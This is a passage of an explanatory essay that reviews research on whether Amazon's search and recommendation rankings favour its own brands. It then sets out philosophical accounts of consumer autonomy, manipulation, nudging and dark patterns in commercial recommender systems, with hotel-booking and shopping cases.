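In a January 2024 survey of 300 British online shoppers, 78 percent already believed that Amazon favoured products it sold itself, and 74 percent said they would buy just as much if an investigation proved it. People may not act as they say they will, but the answers suggest that fear of losing customers is a weak restraint on Amazon.

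### Why the audits disagree

Much of the dispute is about quality that researchers can't observe. Of the three audits, only Jürgensmeier and Skiera's adjusts for how well a product already sells. There is a good case for adjusting, because strong sales can reflect qualities that a star rating doesn't capture, and Amazon states that it uses purchases to rank products.

Adjusting for sales can hide bias, because a good rank itself produces sales. Suppose Amazon moved its own kettle from rank 8 to rank 3 a year ago, and sales doubled. The kettle now sells as well as other products at rank 3, so a researcher who adjusts for sales will find no favouritism. Without the adjustment, though, the researcher may mistake real popularity for bias. Adjusting for the number of reviews has the same problem, because products that more people see and buy collect more reviews.

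The adjustment for sales can't explain the whole disagreement. Before any adjustment, Amazon Basics products were about 10 percent less visible than the rivals that Jürgensmeier and Skiera chose, while the other two audits found Amazon's brands well ahead. The choice of rivals probably explains part of this difference. Jürgensmeier and Skiera picked established products from the same narrow category and left out weak sellers. Farronato and colleagues, like Waldfogel, compared Amazon's brands with everything the search returned, including obscure products that few people want.

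Advertising may explain another part of the difference. In the paid results, which Jürgensmeier and Skiera left out of their test, Amazon Basics products were 2.9 times as visible as the rivals. They conjecture that Amazon uses advertising to make up for the visibility its brand lacks in unpaid results. Amazon's practices may also have changed between 2020 and 2023, or differed between countries.

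### Ways around unobserved quality

Researchers can avoid the problem by studying a sudden change. In September 2023, the EU designated Amazon a gatekeeper, a dominant platform that must follow special rules, including a ban on self-preferencing. Waldfogel found that Amazon's brands kept a ranking advantage of about 30 positions until the end of October, when it dropped abruptly to about 20. The appeal of a whole range of products rarely changes that fast, and the other major brands he tracked kept their positions. He therefore concludes that Amazon changed how it treated its own brands.

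The cause of the drop is harder to establish. The gap shrank by a similar amount outside the EU, and the US Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon in the same month as the EU designation. Amazon may also have produced some of the change by withdrawing products from sale, since the change was mostly in which products appeared. Nor does the drop show which level was neutral. Amazon told the EU in March 2024 that its rankings were unbiased. Waldfogel argues that if this was true, the earlier rankings had favoured Amazon.

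Chen and Tsai (2021), in *Steering via Algorithmic Recommendations*, kept quality constant by following the same product as its sellers changed. They studied Amazon's "Frequently Bought Together" box, which suggests up to two additional products, and collected five rounds of data on 6.7 million products. When Amazon ran out of a product that other firms still had in stock, the product's chance of being recommended fell by 8 percentage points. A 20 percent change in price or popularity moved that chance by only 0.3 points. Their later published article (Chen and Tsai, 2024) reports the same 8-point drop.

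The product is identical in this comparison, but the service may differ, and shoppers may value Amazon's fast delivery. Chen and Tsai therefore looked at products that other firms sell but Amazon stores and ships, and found that the box favoured Amazon's own offers over these too. They also found that recommendations for products sold by Amazon were less effective at producing sales, as one would expect if some of them were poor matches.

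In their first comparison, Jürgensmeier and Skiera used a similar design for search results and found little evidence that Amazon favoured itself. Amazon may therefore have favoured itself in its recommendation boxes but not in search, though the results may also differ because the two studies cover different countries. Neither design works for Amazon Basics products, because no other firm sells them.

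A newer audit by Dendorfer and Seibel examined Amazon's "Similar item to consider" box. On the US site, the box often shows a rival beside an Amazon Basics product, but the Canadian site systematically leaves such rivals out. Products recommended in the United States but not in Canada sold 11 percent less. The comparison uses the US box as a guide to what a neutral Canadian box would show, which is reasonable if shoppers in the two countries have similar tastes.

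All these audits examine only products already for sale on the site, but Amazon can also gain an advantage through its contracts with manufacturers. *Demand Steering and Market Selection* (Li and Shakhgildyan, 2026), a preliminary draft, studies a 2018 agreement that gave Amazon privileged access to Apple products and restricted other sellers. The number of firms selling iPads on Amazon fell by nearly 90 percent, and the number of iPad products fell by more than half, mainly because older models disappeared. The loss of those sellers did not by itself raise prices. An audit of search ranks after 2018 would have missed the change because it could examine only the products that remained.

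### What happens when Amazon's brands disappear

*Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice* (Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, 2025) reports a field experiment designed to measure how much shoppers lose, which a gap in rank doesn't show. Participants were recruited between June and October 2023, just before the drop that Waldfogel found. A browser extension hid Amazon's brands from one randomly chosen group, hid an equal number of random products from a second, and changed nothing for a third. In all, 1,579 people chose products such as batteries, socks and paper towels for a wish list. They had a reason to choose carefully because one in three of those who finished the tasks received a product from their list.

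Amazon's brands made up 9 percent of choices in the unchanged group and 2 percent in the group that couldn't see them in search. People in the second group chose products with similar prices and star ratings but fewer reviews, about 19,000 on average compared with 28,000. They didn't search for longer, and over the next eight weeks they didn't visit other online shops more often.

The experiment also let the team estimate unobserved quality. When the extension hid a product, those below it moved up, although Amazon had not judged them any better. By comparing each product's original position with the one shoppers saw, the team could separate the effect of position from the appeal that led Amazon to rank the product there. About half of the link between rank and choice reflected appeal.

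Farronato and colleagues then used a model to estimate how much shoppers valued Amazon's brands. Removing the brands would reduce consumer surplus by 5.4 percent (5.5 percent in a revised abstract), or about 17 cents per search. Removing the same number of random products would reduce it by 3 percent. Most of the harm from removing Amazon's brands comes from losing options that some people like, and only about a tenth comes from higher prices at other sellers.

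Amazon's brands ranked about six positions higher in the unpaid results than rivals with the same visible features. Adjusting for appeal that the data did not capture narrowed the gap only to about five positions. Yet moving Amazon's brands down five positions in the model reduced consumer surplus slightly, by 0.26 percent.

These results are compatible because tastes differ. Suppose shoppers look at only two products. Two rival brands are each worth 3 to everyone, while Amazon's is worth 10 to one shopper in five and 1 to the rest, or 2.8 on average. A ranking by average value shows the two rivals, and everyone gets 3. If Amazon's product replaces one of them, a fifth of shoppers get 10 and the others still get 3, for an average of 4.4. A test based on average appeal would classify Amazon's product as ranked too high, even though its placement makes shoppers better off on average. So even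 a gap that quality can't explain doesn't prove commercial steering, because a system that served only consumers might also have placed the product there.

The estimated effect of demoting Amazon's brands is less certain than the experimental results because the team never showed shoppers a page with those brands lower down and set shoppers' average price sensitivity using outside data. The participants were frequent Amazon customers who shopped on a computer. Fradkin took a job at Amazon in August 2025, after the team had completed the research.

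They also found no sign that search results varied with shoppers' demographic traits. This is somewhat reassuring about personalised steering, but Amazon could still treat people differently according to how they shop, such as by whether they compare prices. The model also doesn't account for firms entering the market, leaving it or changing their products in response to a change in the ranking. If Amazon's advantage discourages a rival from developing a better battery, an eight-week experiment can't measure the loss to shoppers.

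## What consumer autonomy is and how recommendations can affect it

Economists usually measure the harm from steering as lost consumer surplus, but steering can also raise concerns about autonomy, or governing one's own choices. A guest who learns that a hotel site ranked its rooms by commission may object even if the room was fine, because the site interfered with a decision that was theirs to make. Philosophers disagree about what autonomy requires, so a recommendation that reduces it on one account can be harmless on another.

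Autonomy concerns whether the desires that move a person to act are independent and authentic, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*. It differs somewhat from freedom, which concerns whether anything stops the person from acting. The word can describe a whole life or a single choice, so someone who is autonomous in most of their life can still make a booking that hardly reflects their own desires.

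Four cases help to compare the accounts:

- **Case A:** A hotel site ranks by commission and labels the paid results.
- **Case B:** The site ranks in the same way but drops the labels.
- **Case C:** A shop learns that a user buys carelessly late at night, and shows them dearer goods then.
- **Case D:** A user gladly lets a streaming service choose all their music.

### Endorsing one's own desires

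Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to act on that desire. Frankfurt uses the term "second-order volition" for a desire about which of one's desires should lead to action. Wanting to have a desire does not by itself count as one. Pomona College's notes on the paper recount its example of a doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving to understand patients better, but does not want to take the drug.

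An unwilling addict takes the drug against his own second-order volition, and Frankfurt thinks the addict can meaningfully say that a force other than his own moved him. A willing addict is delighted with his craving. In Frankfurt's view, he takes the drug freely, but his will is not free because the craving would have moved him whatever he thought of it. Other addicts never consider which of their desires should move them. Frankfurt calls such creatures wantons, and includes all non-human animals, young children and some adults among them.

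One objection is that second-order desires may also come from outside, such as from upbringing or advertising. If a third-order desire has to approve them, a fourth must approve the third, and so on. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) distinguishes two replies. Frankfurt's structural reply concerns how a person's desires fit together now, while Gerald Dworkin's procedural reply concerns how the person came to endorse them. For Dworkin, endorsement doesn't make a desire autonomous if someone else produced that endorsement by deception or by bypassing the person's reflection.

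On the endorsement account, a recommender reduces a person's autonomy only if it gets them to act on a desire that they want not to act on. An unplanned purchase is not enough. Suppose someone who is saving for a deposit sees new trainers every time they open a shopping app and finally buys a pair. If they wish they had not acted on that desire, they resemble the unwilling addict.

Brown (2026) argues in *Recommended Selves* that current recommenders produce such conflicts by design, because they learn from behaviour. Suppose a user skips one video and watches the next for twelve seconds. They may have enjoyed it, found it eye-catching but a waste of time, hated it, or stopped scrolling because their spouse was talking to them. The system records the same twelve seconds in each case. Brown takes the underlying point from the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that choices alone don't reveal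 what people prefer. An observer who sees a smoker light up can't tell whether the smoker is enjoying a reward or feeling ashamed.

This shows that a system trained on clicks can't distinguish the desires its users endorse from the ones they reject. It would favour the rejected desires only if people clicked disproportionately on things they would rather avoid. Brown cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song that suggests people do this on their phones. The researchers offered participants screen-time limits that were hard to override, and 78 percent set binding limits and still had them in place in the final weeks, without being paid to do so. Their screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent.

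Brown writes about social media feeds, and the argument is weaker for shops. Buying a sofa takes more thought than pausing on a video, and if the customer returns it, the shop learns that something went wrong. Cheap one-tap purchases are probably more like using a feed.

Recommendations can also help people find out what they want. Brown discusses Ellie House, a BBC journalist to whom Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters. The suggestions prompted House to question her sexuality, and she realised for herself that she was bisexual. But people can draw the wrong conclusion if they don't know why they are seeing something. In a hypothetical example of Brown's, a progressive Muslim woman sees posts aimed at conservative women simply because of her address. She decides that she must behave like a conservative and distances herself from her relatives. Paid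 placement can mislead people in the same way. Someone who keeps seeing expensive watches may think the recommendations reflect their taste when a watchmaker has paid for the space.

### Responding to reasons

People can wholeheartedly endorse a desire and still be unable to see what is wrong with it. The philosopher Susan Wolf gives the example of JoJo, who was raised by a brutal dictator to share his values. JoJo approves of his own cruelty, so he passes Frankfurt's test. On a reasons account, people govern themselves only if they can recognise the considerations that bear on a choice and act on them. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, attribute a view of this kind to John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, and add that it presumably requires some ability to predict consequences and weigh pros and cons. *Autonomy and Orthonomy* defends a strong version,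 in which self-government always depends on the capacity to govern oneself well.

It is hard to say which reasons are good without overruling people with unusual tastes. This is easier in shopping than in morality, because the buyer's own aims can usually set the standard. If a guest wants quiet, a nightclub downstairs is a reason against choosing the hotel, even if other people would enjoy it.

A recommender reduces autonomy on this account if it makes a choice less sensitive to such reasons. It can hide a relevant fact, state a false one, or reach people when they won't weigh the facts they have. One way to check is to ask whether a guest would have chosen a different hotel if this one had cost more or if reviewers had complained about the noise. If only a lower position on the page would have changed the decision, the guest was responding to the position.

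Following a ranking can still be reasonable. First place is good evidence that a hotel will suit the guest if the site ranks hotels by suitability, but much poorer evidence if it ranks them by commission. The two kinds of ranking may look identical on the page.

### Independence from another's will

Garnett, in *The Autonomous Life*, defines autonomy without referring to reasons or to the structure of desires. An autonomous person is simply hard for others to subject to their wills. Getting someone to do something means acting so as to bring it about, and the more an action raises the likelihood of the result, the more clearly it counts. This becomes subjection only if two defences both fail:

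- **Reasonable resistance:** The person could reasonably have refused the offer or stood up to the threat.
- **Conformity of wills:** The person would endorse the other's intention, and the means used, if they knew about them.

Garnett illustrates the second defence with someone who hires a hypnotist to help them quit smoking. The client endorses this influence, so it does not threaten their autonomy. If the hypnotist also plants a desire to buy her own book, the client has not endorsed that influence. Under this defence, what matters is whether the client endorses the influence, whereas Frankfurt would ask whether the client endorses the desire for the book.

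Recommenders rarely threaten anyone, so conformity of wills matters most. On this account, an operator reduces a user's autonomy only if it intends the user to choose something and makes that choice substantially more likely by means the user would reject if they knew about them. It is debatable whether the operator of a trained system has the required intention. Nobody at a hotel booking company may want a particular guest to book a particular hotel, but the company does want the system to raise revenue by changing what guests book. Delegating the details to software does not seem to excuse it.

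The account also treats two practices differently, though most guests would see little difference between them. If a site drops a hotel from its list, it changes the guest's options, and on Garnett's wording this is subjection only if no reasonable alternative remains. Moving the hotel to page five leaves the options the same, and the judgement then depends on whether the guest would endorse the move.

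Garnett's account treats autonomy as a property of people rather than of single choices. On this account, someone who is easy to manipulate lacks autonomy even if they happen never to meet a manipulator. It seems to follow that a shop with a record of a user's weak moments has made that user less autonomous even before it uses the record.

In *Recommender Systems and Autonomy*, Djeffal, Hitrova and Magrani define autonomy as both independence from controlling influences and the capacity to act intentionally. They think recommenders need explicit safeguards because designers and users have different interests, and they cite fieldwork in which American developers described a common goal of "hooking" people.

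### Having enough to choose from

Joseph Raz thinks of an autonomous person as part-author of their own life. Penner explains in *Taking Raz Seriously* that autonomy requires certain mental capacities, independence from coercion and manipulation, and an adequate range of significant options. To show why options matter, Raz imagines a man who has fallen into a pit. Nobody pushed or tricked him, and his mind works well, but he isn't autonomous because he has only trivial things left to decide.

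A recommender reduces autonomy by narrowing someone's options only if it leaves them without enough worthwhile alternatives in a matter that helps to shape their life. Hiding one hotel among a thousand falls far short of this, but a job site that never showed some users whole professions might qualify. Recommenders can also widen the range of options people can use, by helping them find things they would otherwise miss in a vast catalogue.

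Having more options is not always better for autonomy. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall discusses enticing options, which people tend to take if they are available. Some of these lead people away from plans that matter to them, as the Sirens' song did to sailors, so removing them can serve autonomy. Wall also thinks the range of options must include some that the person considers worthwhile. For example, a choice of ten thousand phone cases would not help someone who wants a camera.

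Raz goes further, arguing that autonomy is valuable only in pursuit of the good, so people lose nothing valuable when they lose bad options. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* (2025) concludes that this is too strong, and Wall argues that some people need access to bad options. If Raz is right, a platform that hides worthless products takes nothing valuable from its users, but it still has to judge correctly which products are worthless.

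### Where the accounts disagree

The table is based on the assumptions that the guest in case A notices and understands the labels, that the ranking in case B changes the guest's choice, and that the user in case D can take back control at any time.

| Case | Endorsement | Reasons | Independence | Options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Labelled commission ranking | No loss | No loss | Possible loss | No loss |
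| B. Unlabelled commission ranking | No loss for Frankfurt, probable loss for Dworkin | Loss | Loss | No loss |
| C. Dearer goods at night | Depends on the shopper | Loss | Loss | Little or no loss |
| D. Delegated music | No loss | No loss | No loss | No loss |

Case B shows a weakness in Frankfurt's account. The guest wants a quiet room at a fair price and is happy to act on that desire. The ranking doesn't change the desire, but it misleads the guest about which hotel will satisfy it. Most commercial steering probably works this way, by changing beliefs about products, so an account based only on desires won't cover it. Dworkin can object to the deception, but only because he adds a condition about how other people treat the guest. The reasons account applies more directly, because the guest took the hotel's first place in the ranking as evidence of a good match. On the independence account,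 the guest has lost autonomy if they would have rejected the site's method had they known about it, as most guests presumably would.

In case A the label corrects the false evidence, which satisfies the reasons account. Garnett's condition is stricter, because a person can know about an influence without endorsing it. In one of his examples, a parent does not want anyone to convince them that their missing child is probably dead. Someone who convinces them anyway, even with good evidence, subjects the parent to a foreign will. By the same logic, a tired guest who reads "Ad", resents it and still books the top hotel may have lost some independence, although the label makes the ranking easier to resist.

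On the endorsement account, the answer in case C depends on how the shopper regards these purchases. A shopper who regrets them and wants to stop is like the unwilling addict, while one who enjoys a midnight splurge is like the willing addict. A shopper who has never thought about it is, in this respect, a wanton, and has no second-order volition that the shop could override. This result is uncomfortable because unreflective shoppers may be the easiest to exploit.

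The shop's conduct is harder to defend on the other accounts. The shop didn't make the user tired, but it chose the hours when a price difference they would notice at noon doesn't affect their choice. This can also be true of someone who enjoys splurging. Few people would endorse a plan to wait until they were careless. But if the more expensive goods are better and the user can see that, there is nothing wrong with the purchase on the reasons account.

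All four accounts allow the delegation in case D, but they differ on what could make it a loss of autonomy. For Frankfurt, it becomes one if the user comes to dislike the arrangement and can't stop. On the reasons account, delegation is sensible as long as the user would notice if the music got worse. Bonicalzi and colleagues warn of automation complacency, a tendency to accept automated solutions passively, which would make users less likely to notice. On the independence account, the user has agreed to let the service choose music they will like. If it favours tracks that cost it less, it is doing what the hypnotist did with her book.

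Wall's distinction between choosing a life autonomously and continuing to live it autonomously is useful for the options account. He uses John Stuart Mill's example of women who freely enter polygamous marriages that leave them little further choice. Wall thinks an autonomous life requires people to go on making their own decisions, though it leaves room for binding commitments. Letting a recommender choose one's music is a small commitment that the user can reverse in seconds. Someone who also let recommenders choose their food, travel, news and dates might have chosen that life, but would make very few of the decisions in it.

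### How recommendations threaten autonomy and support it

Bonicalzi and colleagues name three threats that recommenders pose to autonomy, one of which is manipulation and deception. For example, people may buy an extra set of garden tools for motives they would have rejected given time to think. This can damage both endorsement and responsiveness to reasons.

Another concern is that recommenders can reshape people's identities. A system puts a user in a category, shows them more of what others in it like, and may lead them to see themselves as, say, a fan of a music genre that had never mattered much to them. This complicates the endorsement account, because the system may be changing the self that is supposed to approve or reject its influence. The paper's argument is philosophical, and experiments would be needed to show how often this happens.

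The remaining threat is to knowledge and critical thinking. Recommenders can spread misleading content, or show people so much similar content that they see few reasons to change their minds. The evidence cited for this comes mostly from news and social media. In shops, the nearest equivalent may be popularity bias, which hides less obvious matches.

Not every influence on a choice is a loss of autonomy. Bonicalzi and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that even trivial features of a situation affect decisions, though critics contest many of the individual results. If autonomy required being free of all such influences, nobody would have it in an ordinary supermarket either. Milano and colleagues place recommenders' interventions on a range from benign filtering, through nudging, to manipulation and coercion.

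Besides saving time, recommendations can support autonomy. If a system removes options people would have rejected anyway, they can focus on the differences they care about, such as whether a cheaper room is worth a longer walk. Their choice then reflects their own reasons and tastes better than one made from an unfiltered list. Bonicalzi and colleagues add that deferring to a reliable source can itself be a reasonable exercise of autonomy when time is short. They also think a system may sometimes describe people's tastes more accurately than people could themselves, because introspection is unreliable.

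The argument is weaker as a defence of commercial rankings. Shortening a list of a thousand hotels to ten increases the guest's autonomy if it removes hotels they would have rejected. A list ranked by commission saves the guest just as much effort, but it may remove the hotels they would have liked best.

### Autonomy and welfare

A person can lose autonomy and still be better off. Suppose the shop in case C shows a user an expensive mattress at midnight. They buy it without comparing prices, and it cures their back pain. The cheaper mattress they would have chosen in the morning would not have helped. The shop still exploited their carelessness, so the purchase was less autonomous on the reasons and independence accounts.

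Conversely, a consumer can choose autonomously and end up worse off. A guest in case A notices the labels, re-sorts by price, reads the reviews and picks a cheap hotel beside the station, where the trains keep them awake. They would have slept better in the hotel the site promoted.

Wall treats autonomy as one of several parts of well-being. On that view the mattress buyer lost something of value, though the relief from pain may well outweigh it. Wall also imagines someone who always gets what they would have chosen but has no control over what they get. People would be in this position if they had a perfect recommender they could not refuse, and Wall thinks their lives would lack something even if they were satisfied.

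Many philosophers believe that autonomy also matters apart from well-being. They hold, for example, that a doctor must respect a patient's refusal of life-saving treatment even if the treatment would be better for the patient. Milano and colleagues make a similar distinction for recommender systems, classing biased recommendations as a loss of utility but encroachment on autonomy as a violation of rights.

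Consumer surplus can't answer such questions. Farronato and colleagues estimated that moving Amazon's brands down the page would make shoppers slightly worse off, which is a reason to leave the brands where they are. But that estimate doesn't show whether shoppers would endorse the ranking if they knew how Amazon produced it.

A firm can also wrong people whose choices it fails to influence. Bonicalzi and colleagues distinguish being autonomous from having a right to be treated as autonomous. Suppose a firm designs a misleading advertisement for its site and an experienced user sees through it. The user's choice remains their own and they lose no money, but the firm has still treated them as a consumer to exploit.

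## Manipulation, persuasion and nudging

People who feel exploited by a website often say it manipulated them. Manipulation is influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that seems to wrong its target, but philosophers disagree about exactly how to define it. Some definitions cover most commercial recommendation, and others only a small part of it.

The table shows how a shop might use different kinds of influence to sell an expensive washing machine.

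| Influence | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Gives the buyer reasons to assess | The shop shows that the machine uses half as much electricity as a cheaper one |
| Coercion | Leaves the buyer no other reasonable option | The shop has the buyer's old machine in for repair and won't return it unless they buy a new one |
| Deception | Plants a false belief | The shop says the cheaper machine has sold out when it hasn't |
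| Nudge | Changes the choice architecture without removing options or changing prices much | The shop lists the expensive machine first |
| Manipulation | Disputed | The shop works out that the buyer's kitchen has just flooded, and promotes the expensive machine while they are too stressed to compare |

These categories overlap. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, treat deception as one form of manipulation and consider only some nudges manipulative. They see a nutrition label as harmless because it encourages people to stop and think. Putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria is "plausibly manipulative" in their view because it relies on a bias that diners don't notice, though the benefit may justify it. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who introduced the idea of nudging, wanted to help people make better choices, but a shop can use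 the same techniques to raise its margin.

### Influence that stays hidden

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities. An influence is covert if the person doesn't notice it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting their choice. These vulnerabilities include common biases, such as following the crowd, and personal circumstances, such as debt or illness.

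A doctor who advertises on a health website is probably just informing people, but a psychiatrist would be manipulating people by showing ads only to those with suspected depression, at the hours when they were likely to feel worst. Digital services make this kind of targeting easier because they collect data on people's weak points and can change what each person sees. People also stop paying attention to an interface once they are used to it.

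The main objection is that some manipulation happens in full view. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk describes Zaire, an expert in online marketing who sees more and more ads for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly why she sees them and tries to ignore them, but she starts to doubt her decision not to have children. Klenk thinks the marketers manipulate her even though she understands their method and profit motive. A defender could reply that she doesn't notice the ads affecting her at the time. But people rarely notice any influence as it happens, so by this standard almost every influence would count as hidden.

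Klenk also argues that the definition makes manipulation depend too much on the victim. Suppose a car salesman tells a buyer to imagine their colleagues' faces when they see the car. Under the definition, this appeal to pride is not manipulation if the buyer sees through it, although the salesman does the same thing either way. Susser and colleagues regard the attempt to hide the influence as central, so they can answer that the salesman tried to manipulate the buyer and failed. That seems right for the salesman but doesn't explain Zaire's case, because her marketers succeed without hiding anything from her.

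### Influence that leads to a mistake

Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) describes manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it settles on something that matters little to the choice. On this view, a hotel site can manipulate a guest with a true statement. "Only two rooms left" may be accurate for one hotel and still cause unwarranted worry if hundreds of similar rooms are free nearby.

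This account covers open manipulation better than the hidden-influence account does, because a person can know that someone is trying to make them feel guilty and still feel more guilt than they should. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls this account the most significant attempt to define manipulation by what the influencer is trying to do.

Philosophers disagree about whose standards determine whether an influence is manipulative. Suppose a shop assistant sincerely believes that a magnetic bracelet cures arthritis and persuades a customer to buy one. On Noggle's 1996 account, the assistant is mistaken but not manipulative, because influence is manipulative only if the influencer regards the belief as faulty. Other philosophers use an objective standard, by which the assistant manipulates the customer without knowing it. A recommender system has no view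 about which beliefs are faulty, so applying Noggle's account to one means considering what its staff think.

Pressure is harder to fit into Noggle's account of manipulation. Someone who gets ten reminders about an abandoned shopping basket may finally buy the item just to make them stop, without holding any false belief about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes how Noggle has since widened the account to cover such cases. In the 2025 version, manipulation works by inducing a mistake, and acting against one's own better judgement counts as a mistake. It remains debatable whether all manipulative pressure works this way, since buying the item might be a sensible way to stop the reminders.

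### Influence that is indifferent to reasons

Klenk defines manipulation by how the influencer chose the method. A seller acts manipulatively if they use a method to get the buyer to do, think or feel something without caring whether it reveals to the buyer any reasons for doing so. Klenk first called such influence "careless" but now speaks of indifference, explaining in *Rethinking Manipulation* that "careless" wrongly suggested lazy people rather than clever schemers.

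Suppose a shop tests two versions of a product page for a washing machine. One gives the noise level, and the other says that 14 people are looking at the machine. The shop will keep whichever version sells more. If the version with the noise level wins, buyers learn something useful. The shop has still acted manipulatively on Klenk's definition, because it would have dropped that version if the other had sold better.

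That makes the definition very broad. Klenk accepts that it covers many ordinary sales, but replies that manipulation isn't always wrong. Parents, for example, often influence small children without giving them reasons. This reply keeps the definition consistent but makes it less useful to a critic of recommender systems, who would still have to show that the manipulation was wrong.

The accounts of manipulation also require different evidence. To find hidden influence, a researcher could ask users what they noticed. To apply Noggle's account, the researcher would check what users came to believe and what the firm expected them to believe. To find indifference, the researcher would look at the firm's records of why it kept one design and dropped another.

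### Applying the accounts to cases A, B and C

The table applies the three accounts to three of the earlier cases. As before, the guest in case A notices and understands the labels.

| Case | Hidden influence | Induced mistake | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Labelled commission ranking | No | Probably not | Probably yes |
| B. Unlabelled commission ranking | Yes | Yes, if the site expects guests to misread the ranking | Yes |
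| C. Dearer goods at night | Yes | Depends on the purchase | Yes |

In case A, the labels show the guest why the hotel ranks first, so the influence isn't hidden and the guest forms no false belief. But the site's operator would presumably use the same order whether or not that order showed guests a reason to book. If the operator added the labels only because the law required them, its attitude to guests hasn't changed.

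Case B can count as manipulation under all three accounts. Guests take a hotel's high position as a sign that it suits them, and the site profits from that error. Under Noggle's 1996 account, the staff would not be manipulating guests if they believed that guests knew about the commissions. But that is hard to believe, since the firm removed the labels because bookings fell when guests could see them.

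In case C, the shop chooses the hour because the user is careless then, and it hides this reason. It induces a mistake if the user overlooks the price or buys against their better judgement, but not if they can see that the more expensive goods are better and want them.

### From nudges to hypernudges

In *'Hypernudge'*, Yeung (2017) uses the title term for nudging that relies on large amounts of data to tailor the choice architecture to each person and keep adjusting it. A simple nudge, such as putting food at eye level in a cafeteria, is the same for every diner until someone moves the food. According to the paper's abstract, hypernudges channel attention and decisions in directions the designer prefers. Yeung describes three kinds of feedback. The system changes what a person sees when their behaviour changes, sends data back to the operator, and makes further adjustments in light of trends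 among other users.

Personalisation can make a nudge profitable even if the nudge has no effect on average. Suppose a countdown clock makes half of a shop's customers 3 percentage points more likely to buy, but annoys the other half and makes them 3 points less likely to buy. Showing the clock to everyone doesn't change overall sales. If the shop can tell the two groups apart and shows the clock only to the first, the share of all customers who buy rises by 1.5 points.

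A system that adjusts continuously can respond when a shopper learns to ignore a tactic, as people learn to ignore most advertising. If countdown clocks stop working, it can show a message about what the shopper's friends have bought, and keep changing tactics until one works. Shoppers also find it harder to warn one another, because each may see a different page. The same methods could help someone keep to a budget if the operator chose that goal.

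### How much these designs change behaviour

Most evidence on nudging comes from studies of ordinary nudges, and researchers disagree about how well they work. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) combined more than 200 studies of about two million people and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. An effect of that size would raise the share of people choosing an option from half to about two thirds.

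They also saw signs of publication bias, meaning that successful studies were more likely to be published. This matters most for small studies, which usually need a large effect to produce a statistically significant result. When unsuccessful studies go unpublished, the published ones exaggerate how well nudges work. Maier and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data and corrected for this bias. The average effect fell to 0.04, which would raise a share of 50 percent only to about 52 percent.

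Publication bias is much less of a problem when researchers report trials whatever the result. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) covers all 126 trials run by two American teams that test nudges for governments. The nudges raised the share of people who did what the designers wanted by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points in a sample of published academic studies. The two groups of studies tested different nudges, so publication bias may not explain the whole gap.

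Shops' designs could still be harmful even if nudges have a small effect on average. Maier and colleagues found that effects varied a great deal, so some nudges may work well, and online shops can test many versions and keep the most profitable. Few studies in these reviews examined hypernudges, so it is unclear from the reviews how much personalisation adds to the effect.

The evidence is stronger for dark patterns, interface designs that push users into decisions they would not otherwise make. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2021) reports a field experiment on the ticket site StubHub. In 2015, the site randomly showed some American visitors the full price from the start and others a price that left out fees until checkout. Those who saw the fees late spent about 21 percent more and were about 14 percent more likely to complete a purchase. They also chose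 better, more expensive seats. The design affected even experienced users, and StubHub later used it across the site.

In an online experiment reported in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) offered Americans a data-protection plan that participants believed would cost them money. About 11 percent accepted when the page gave a plain choice. The share rose to 26 percent with mild dark patterns, such as marking acceptance as "recommended", and to 42 percent with aggressive ones that made refusal tedious. The aggressive versions angered people, but the mild ones caused little backlash. A firm worried about losing customers might therefore avoid aggressive designs and still more than double its sales with mild ones.

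Neither experiment tested a recommender system. The experiments show that page design can change what people buy, but not how often recommendations do this by exploiting a weakness.

### The argument that commercial recommendation is manipulative

Critics of commercial recommendation can put their case in five premises:

1. Operators optimise commercial recommendations for their own gain.
2. The recommendations work through means that users do not notice.
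3. They exploit predictable weaknesses.
4. Influence of this kind is manipulative.
5. Manipulation wrongs people by undermining their autonomy.

If all five premises are true, commercial recommendation wrongs the people who use it. Each premise is true of some systems, but the argument works only if all five are true of the same system.

### Whether the profit motive matters

Few people would deny the first premise, but it is also true of every honest shop, where a customer who doesn't like the offer can leave. Nys and Engelen (2022), in *Commercial Online Choice Architecture*, recall Adam Smith's point that butchers, brewers and bakers provide our dinner out of self-interest.

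Nys and Engelen argue that if customers' preferences aren't fixed, a cleverly designed shop can lead people to want more, or more expensive, things than they came for. They also think a company's motives matter even when the customer benefits. A fitness app may help people take the extra run they had planned, but the company cares about their plans only as long as doing so is profitable. Nys and Engelen find this indifference morally troubling in itself.

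Nys and Engelen make motives central because definitions based only on the means of influence cover too much. Yawning is contagious and bypasses reason, but someone who yawns by accident isn't manipulating the people nearby. Many decisions that we respect, such as whom to marry, also rest partly on hunches. Manipulation is distinct because someone deliberately uses such influences for their own ends. Nys and Engelen accuse Susser and colleagues, who define manipulation as hidden influence, of neglecting this. The criticism seems unfair, since that definition already requires intention.

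Emphasising motives creates a problem. Suppose two hotel sites use the same ranking, but a charity runs one to help guests and a company runs the other to make money. Guests would see the same page and book the same rooms on either site. It seems odd to judge the two rankings very differently, although we might well trust the charity more to fix a fault.

### Whether software without intentions can manipulate

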